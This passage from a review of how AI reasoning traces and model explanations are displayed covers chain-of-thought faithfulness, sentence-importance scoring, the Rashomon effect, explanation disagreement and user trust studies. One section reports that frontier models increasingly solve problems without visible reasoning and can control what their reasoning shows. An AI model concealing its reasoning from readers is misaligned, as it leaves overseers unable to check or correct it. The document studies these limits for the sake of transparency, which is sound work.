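A more direct approach is to change the trace and see whether the same model's answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect varied widely between tasks, and in some the answer depended little on the written reasoning. If a model gives the same answer without a trace, a display that presents the trace as the reason for that answer is misleading.

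*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, applies this idea to single sentences. One of its methods generates many continuations of a trace from a given sentence, and many more from the same point with a different sentence in its place. If the answers differ between the two groups, the sentence mattered. In a simplified form,

importance = share of original answers with the sentence − share without it.

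Suppose a model is assessing a loan and writes "The applicant has a guarantor." With that sentence, 95 of 100 continuations end in approval. If a different sentence replaces it, 55 do, so its importance is 40 percentage points. For "Let me double-check," the figures might be 95 and 94. Bogdan and colleagues found that the most influential sentences were often those in which the model planned or backtracked.

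A display could use such scores to expand the influential sentences and collapse the rest, but the scores may miss steps that can substitute for each other. In the wallet problem, R1 calculated the $5 several times. Removing any one calculation would probably leave the answer unchanged, so each could look unimportant even though the answer depends on at least one of them. The same problem arises with two pixels that don't matter separately but are decisive together.

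The method also takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations for each sentence, a 200-sentence trace requires 20,000 continuations, not counting the versions with replacements. The method needs the raw trace and a model that can continue from any point in it, so users of most leading models can't use it themselves.

Conklin and North propose a cheaper rule for deciding which steps to inspect first:

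priority = uncertainty × consequences.

The rule ranks each step by its uncertainty multiplied by its consequences, meaning the weight of the later conclusions that depend on it. A fairly certain step with an uncertainty of 0.2 and consequences of 10 gets a priority of 2. A doubtful remark with an uncertainty of 0.8 and consequences of 1 gets 0.8, so the reader sees it later. The rule suits readers looking for mistakes, who may care more about what could be wrong than about what influenced the model. Conklin and North present it as an untested hypothesis. It also relies on software to infer from the text which steps depend on which, and those links may not match the model's computation.

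### Checking what a summary leaves out

Researchers could also use importance scores to test summaries, by counting how many of a trace's most influential sentences the summary includes. Roytburg and colleagues outline another test, which is to measure the transfer utility of the summaries that companies provide. If a weak model does much worse with the summary than with the trace, the summary has left out something useful.

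Bhambri's training experiment offers indirect evidence that this happens. In three of four cases, models learned more from R1's full traces than from summaries of them. But details that help train a model may be of little use to a reader, and Bhambri's summaries were much shorter than some that companies provide.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. Users can't check this because they never see the original thinking. A company could test its summaries itself or let outside researchers test them.

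Counting influential sentences wouldn't be enough, because a step can matter to a reader without affecting the answer. Suppose a model considers refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, decides this would be unfair, and approves the loan because the applicant has a guarantor. A summary that mentions only the guarantor includes everything that led to the approval, but an auditor would still want to know that the model had considered the postcode, since the model might decide differently next time.

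Conklin and North want summaries to keep such information visible. Their proposed display has four levels: the conversation, a summary of each exchange, groups of reasoning steps, and the original text. Each summary would link to the steps it covers, show how many are hidden, and preserve unresolved disagreements rather than merge contradictory statements into one smooth sentence. Their prototype has basic views and navigation, but the advanced summaries are still only proposed.

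### Hard problems without visible reasoning

All these displays depend on the model writing down its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked.

ReTrace organises a trace and Hippo lets people edit it, but neither can recover a step that the model never wrote. Readers also can't assume that a short trace means a simple problem. An outline could add to the confusion by making a few sparse remarks look like a full argument. A display would mislead readers less if it showed when the model can reach the same answer without the trace. Whoever runs the model can test this by leaving the trace out.

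Attribution graphs and descriptions of internal states can sometimes reveal steps that a model didn't write down, but they take far more work to read and leave out much of the computation. The institute believes other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

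## Showing more than one viewpoint, 2022 to 2026

Most displays for reasoning traces show the reader more or less of a single account. Other accounts of the same answer may be just as accurate, and a reader who knew about them might act differently.

The loan applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor would be approved on the strength of either her finances or her guarantor alone. If the lender mentions only the guarantor, she may ask a relative to guarantee her next loan too, although her own finances would have been enough. If it mentions only her finances, she may wrongly worry that she would have been refused the loan after a pay cut.

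### Why there can be several good explanations

Those two reasons come from the lender's rule. The choice of explanation method adds more variety, as these scores for the same approval show:

| Method | High income | No past default | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one feature and see whether the decision changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| LIME with a width of 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

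These scores are all correct, because each method measures something different. The first row shows only that no single change would have led to a refusal. A reader who doesn't know that could conclude from the zeros that nothing about the applicant mattered.

Different models can also make the same decision for different reasons. Suppose a bank wants to copy the lender's decisions using at most two features. It could approve anyone with a guarantor, anyone with a guarantor or a high income, or anyone with a guarantor or a clean record. Each rule matches 14 of the lender's 16 decisions, and all three approve this applicant. But a high income is enough for approval under the second rule and irrelevant under the third.

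The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. A Rashomon set contains every model f whose error L is close to that of the best available model f*:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The bank's three rules belong to the set even if ε is zero, because no two-feature rule does better.

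*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of such a set, since another training run could have produced a different one. The paper also cites research in which advice on how to change a decision worked for one model but failed for an equally accurate one. Under the bank's second rule, someone with none of the three advantages would learn that a high income is enough. If the bank then switched to the third rule, that person could raise their income and still be refused. The paper's remedy is to fix, before training, which concepts the explanations can use and how to calculate their influence.

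How much explanations differ in practice depends on the models. In a simulated credit-score example from *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, five types of accurate model had different SHAP values, but all five ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second. The order differed only for the last two features, which were swapped in two of the models and had almost equal true importance (24 and 25).

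*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses a stricter test. It compares models only where they make the same prediction, and counts their disagreement as substantial if the rank correlation between their feature scores is below 0.5. Swapping the last two of four features gives a correlation of 0.8, so the credit example wouldn't count as substantial disagreement. Image classifiers can differ more. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models trained from different random starting weights often relied on markedly different parts of an image to predict the same class. Including less accurate models in the set hardly changed how much the explanations agreed, so requiring higher accuracy probably wouldn't single out one explanation.

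### How practitioners choose between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

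The data scientists wanted the methods to put the same features at the top, in the same order and with the same sign. They didn't expect the scores to match, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria for agreement into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method lists income, guarantor and default record, and another lists guarantor, income and postcode, their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

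The researchers then compared six methods on tables of data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the methods are defined. Four of the six use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature increases. Two of the four essentially report that rate, and the other two also take the feature's value into account. Methods within each pair consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the other pair. For example, if a model calculates 3A + B, and A is 1 and B is 5, it is correct both to rank A first by gradient (3 against 1) and to rank B first by gradient multiplied by value (5 against 3).

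Granularity may also affect how closely explanation methods agree. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. But the two pairs differed in method as well as granularity, so these results don't isolate the effect of granularity.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the reoffending model. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could say which explanation they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and the method that multiplies the gradient by the feature value in 7% of those that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave were general beliefs about a method, such as that it was more recent or had better theory behind it. For another third, they said that one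 explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements at work, seven used their own rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measures such as fidelity.

Choosing between explanations by intuition favours plausible ones over faithful ones. One participant noticed that an explanation cited only age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who picked the more natural-looking explanation would have missed that warning.

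Formal tests don't always identify the right explanation either. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that some tests based on known feature importance give the top score to the same explanation for two models that weigh their features differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This could spare users some confusion, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

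### Many explanations condensed into one

In July 2026, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proposed writing many explanations and keeping what most of them have in common. Its system, RashomonLLM, gives a language model several jobs:

1. Read examples with known outcomes and write rules that explain them. A random fifth of the features is hidden each time, so that the rules don't all rely on the same few.
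2. Predict new cases from the rules.
3. Study the mistakes and revise the rules, then repeat the process until the errors stop falling.
4. Do all of this from 50 differently worded starting prompts, split the resulting explanations into single claims, and keep the claims that appear in more than half of them.

The system predicted which customers would leave a bank with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. When predicting clicks in a live-streaming app, it was 77.1% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised model. The same language model was 65.0% accurate on clicks without explanations or repeated training, and 71.1% accurate when it was trained with irrelevant explanations of the same length. The number of explanations mattered less. Accuracy was 75.5% with one explanation and 76.5% with ten, and using more than 50 brought no further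 improvement.

RashomonLLM uses many viewpoints, but its reader sees only the majority view. If it combined the bank's three rules, it would keep the claim that a guarantor leads to approval, which all three include, and drop the claims about income and the clean record, each of which appears in only one. The result would still match 14 of the lender's 16 decisions, but it would not show how people without a guarantor get a loan.

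A recurring claim is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same language model writes every explanation and can repeat the same mistake. The paper calls an explanation useful if it helps predict outcomes, but it makes no claim about whether explanations help people. It also judges explanations by how well they reflect patterns in the data, so they may not show why another model rejected an applicant.

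### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a display that gives the case against an answer along with the case for it. The idea resembles Freedman and colleagues' graphs of supporting and attacking arguments, but without the scores.

The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered the problems, and the researchers selected problems so that half of its answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

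There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

| What people saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
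|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column differs slightly from what the two before it imply.)

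By Palod and colleagues' own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, and every type of explanation reduced it. Yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. If so, that is a reason to give them explanations.

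Their warning better fits another measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. This was 58.0% for people who read a one-sided argument and 54.2% for people who saw no explanation. But those who read a one-sided argument also accepted many more of the right answers, so a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. Traces barely changed the acceptance of wrong answers, and summaries reduced it slightly. Which measure to use depends on what is at stake. Someone who acts on every answer they accept might look at false trust, while someone who must avoid even one serious error might care more about how many wrong answers they accept.

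The researchers also say that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rate for right answers was 6 percentage points higher than for wrong ones when people saw the answer alone, 21 points higher with either traces or two-sided arguments, and 15 or 16 points higher with the other explanations. Trace readers accepted more right answers and more wrong answers than readers of two-sided arguments did, which made no difference to overall accuracy because half the answers were wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, trace readers would have judged 72% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided arguments 66%.

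The experiment is too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers. The 95% margin of error for that difference is roughly 14 points either way, and it is wider if we account for each person making several judgements. The difference in false trust between traces and two-sided arguments is about one answer. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons.

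Familiarity with a problem may also matter. When people thought they could solve it given more time, two-sided arguments gave the best results, with 64.0% correct judgements and 35.7% false trust, but traces did slightly better on both measures when people said they couldn't solve it. These subgroups are even smaller.

A case against a correct answer can also create doubt without identifying a problem. In the researchers' printed example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and DeepSeek V3's case against the answer mostly lists errors someone might have made, such as mishandling a substitution, without showing that the solution contains any. People who saw both sides accepted 67.7% of the right answers, compared with 75.0% for people who read the trace.

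People's ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said that a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, without seeing the trace. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgements were correct.

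### Advice from several models

A designer can show the opinions of several models instead of asking one model to argue both sides. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how 348 people in Japan used such advice. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 cases, they made a first guess, read the advice and gave a final answer.

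The advisers were decision trees from a Rashomon set. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but their predictions for individual cases often differed. GPT-4o turned the most important features in each prediction into a short explanation. In the main study, each of the 260 participants had one, three or five advisers.

Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that larger panels bring no further benefit, but comparing five advisers with one doesn't show that three are better than five.

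If the advisers had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers are trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably make many of the same errors, and a fourth or fifth may add little information.

Agreement among the advisers had a much clearer effect than their number. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when their first guess had differed from it:

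| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A dissenting adviser made people more likely to keep a right answer but less likely to correct a wrong one. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. When people started with the wrong answer and the majority was right, they switched 90% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 46% if they were split.

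When five advisers split 4 to 1, people's accuracy improved on all three tasks. Accuracy didn't change significantly after a 3-to-2 split, which also lowered people's confidence on two of the tasks. Some participants found disagreement confusing.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the pressure to conform. The researchers didn't assign the splits at random, and unanimous cases were often easier. Following a unanimous panel was also usually sensible. Some participants did report feeling pressure, while others said they had treated the majority as evidence.

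Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views to prompt people to think again, and arranging the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them. They also warn that someone could create an artificial majority by copying an AI. Five copies of one model would look like a consensus but represent a single viewpoint, so a display should show how the advisers differ as well as how they vote.

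### Choosing an explanation for the reader

Few readers would want every available explanation, so a system needs a way to choose among them. XPLAIN's builders marked in advance which steps suited which type of user. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a system that chooses between whole explanation methods and records why. It combines facts about each method with a model of the reader, including what they know and why they want an explanation. The paper's example is an estate agency that must explain a computer's valuation to someone selling a house.

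The system treats possible choices and objections as arguments that can attack each other. It accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever that argument attacks, and repeats this with the remaining arguments. Suppose one choice is "show this applicant SHAP values" and the objection is "she can't interpret them". If nothing attacks the objection, the system rejects SHAP. Adding the fact that she is a statistician defeats the objection and makes SHAP acceptable again.

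Readers could inspect this record and challenge it, for instance if the system has misjudged what they know. Methnani and colleagues assume that the model of the reader is accurate, although making it accurate may be the hardest part. They haven't tested the system with people. They also choose a single method because combining incompatible ones can mislead, so the reader learns why the system chose an explanation but may not see what another would have shown.

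An organisation that can choose which viewpoint to show can choose one that suits it. Methnani and colleagues warn that organisations can "weaponise" explanations, for example to make people overconfident in an AI system. A lender that profits from having guarantors could tell every applicant who has one that the guarantor secured the loan. This would always be true, but it would encourage people with sound finances to bring in relatives who didn't need to take the risk. A company could also try several explanation methods and publish the one that gave race or postcode the lowest score.

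Any explanation of most large models leaves something out, so selection isn't wrong in itself, but some omissions matter more than others. An explanation can leave out the applicant's postcode without harming her if it had no effect. But if it leaves out the fact that she didn't need a guarantor, her relative could lose a great deal by acting as one unnecessarily. A practical test is whether the reader would decide or believe something different if they knew what was missing.

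Some omissions are also easy to avoid. The lender could write, "Your guarantor was enough for approval, and so were your income and clean record." An applicant who met all ten conditions when any five were enough has 252 minimal sufficient reasons, but the lender could cover them all by writing, "You met ten conditions and needed five."

If there is no such sentence, the explanation could state which question it answers, who or what selected it, and whether other common methods gave a different result. If a company has trained several equally accurate models, the explanation could also state whether any of them would have produced a different decision. An applicant may have little use for most of this, but an auditor could use it to check whether the company chose its method before seeing the results.
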